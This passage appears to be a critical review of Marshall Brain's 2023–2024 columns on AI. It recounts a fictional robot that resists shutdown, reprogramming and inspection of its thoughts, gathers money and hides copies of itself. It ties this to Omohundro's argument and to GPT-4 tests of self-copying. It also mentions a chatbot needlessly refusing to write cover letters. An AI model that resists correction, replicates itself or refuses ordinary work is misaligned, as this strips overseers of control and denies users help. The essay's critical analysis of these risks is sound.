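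The most worrying of these columns is *Artificial intelligence & you* (Brain, 2023), a guide to AI from 6 January 2023, mainly because of a long passage it quotes from *The Doomsday Book*. In the passage, a robot claims in a television interview to be conscious and demands the rights of a person, so that nobody may switch it off, read its thoughts or reprogram it. It has a higher IQ than any human and can score from the half-court line in basketball without looking. It earns money from freelance work online and buys parts to build copies of itself. It has already hidden five copies in case something happens to it after the broadcast, and it refuses to say who made it.

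This robot is closer to what AI researchers fear than the benevolent machines in Brain's 2015 book. It gathers money and makes itself hard to shut down before anyone knows it exists. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would all have reason to do such things, because a machine cannot achieve its goal once people switch it off. In March 2023, two months after Brain's column, OpenAI reported that outside testers had found its new model GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

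Brain explains the robot's behaviour by saying that it has goals, plans and desires as a human being does. He does not use Omohundro's argument or explain in the passage how the robot came to have them, and anyone who wanted to prevent the scenario would have to start with that question. He thought the AI of early 2023 was not yet capable of acting this way, and noted that experts such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind expected AGI within 10 to 15 years.

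In the same column, Brain played down the threat to programmers. He argued that ChatGPT could write only short pieces of code, so it would speed up programmers as a backhoe speeds up someone with a shovel. But one person with a backhoe can replace a whole crew with shovels, so the comparison is less comforting than he intended. AI systems have also passed the limit he described and now write entire programs. Brain may have had doubts, since three weeks later he put mass layoffs of white-collar workers on his bingo card.

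On 10 February 2023, Brain described the race to compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft was putting $10 billion into OpenAI, Google was preparing a chatbot called Bard, and Baidu was building one in China. He found all this "fascinating". His main complaint was that large companies are cautious and that ChatGPT was becoming more restrictive. He saw open-source chatbots, which anyone can copy and change, as the solution.

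He had a point that some restrictions are needless. Microsoft's chatbot, for example, reportedly would not write cover letters for job applicants. But others stop a chatbot from helping people build weapons, and anyone who can change an open-source model can remove them. He also quoted a report that Google had moved staff from its research, trust and safety teams to help launch AI products. He used it to show how seriously Google took ChatGPT, but it is also a good example of how competition can weaken safety work.

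His last column on AI in this group, *Drones, security cameras can make our society safer*, appeared on 2 February 2024. In it, Brain (2024) proposed using AI to monitor a city through drones and fixed cameras and call the police whenever it detected a crime. He lists graffiti, muggings, stolen packages and kidnappings among the crimes it could detect. He mentions privacy advocates' concerns about police drones but does not discuss them.

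Four weeks earlier, Brain had put election chaos and civil war on his 2024 card. He doesn't mention the danger that a government fighting to stay in power could use the same cameras to follow its opponents. He also doesn't mention false alarms. If the cameras in a large city recorded a million harmless events a day and the AI mistook one in a thousand for a crime, it would send the police a thousand false alarms a day.
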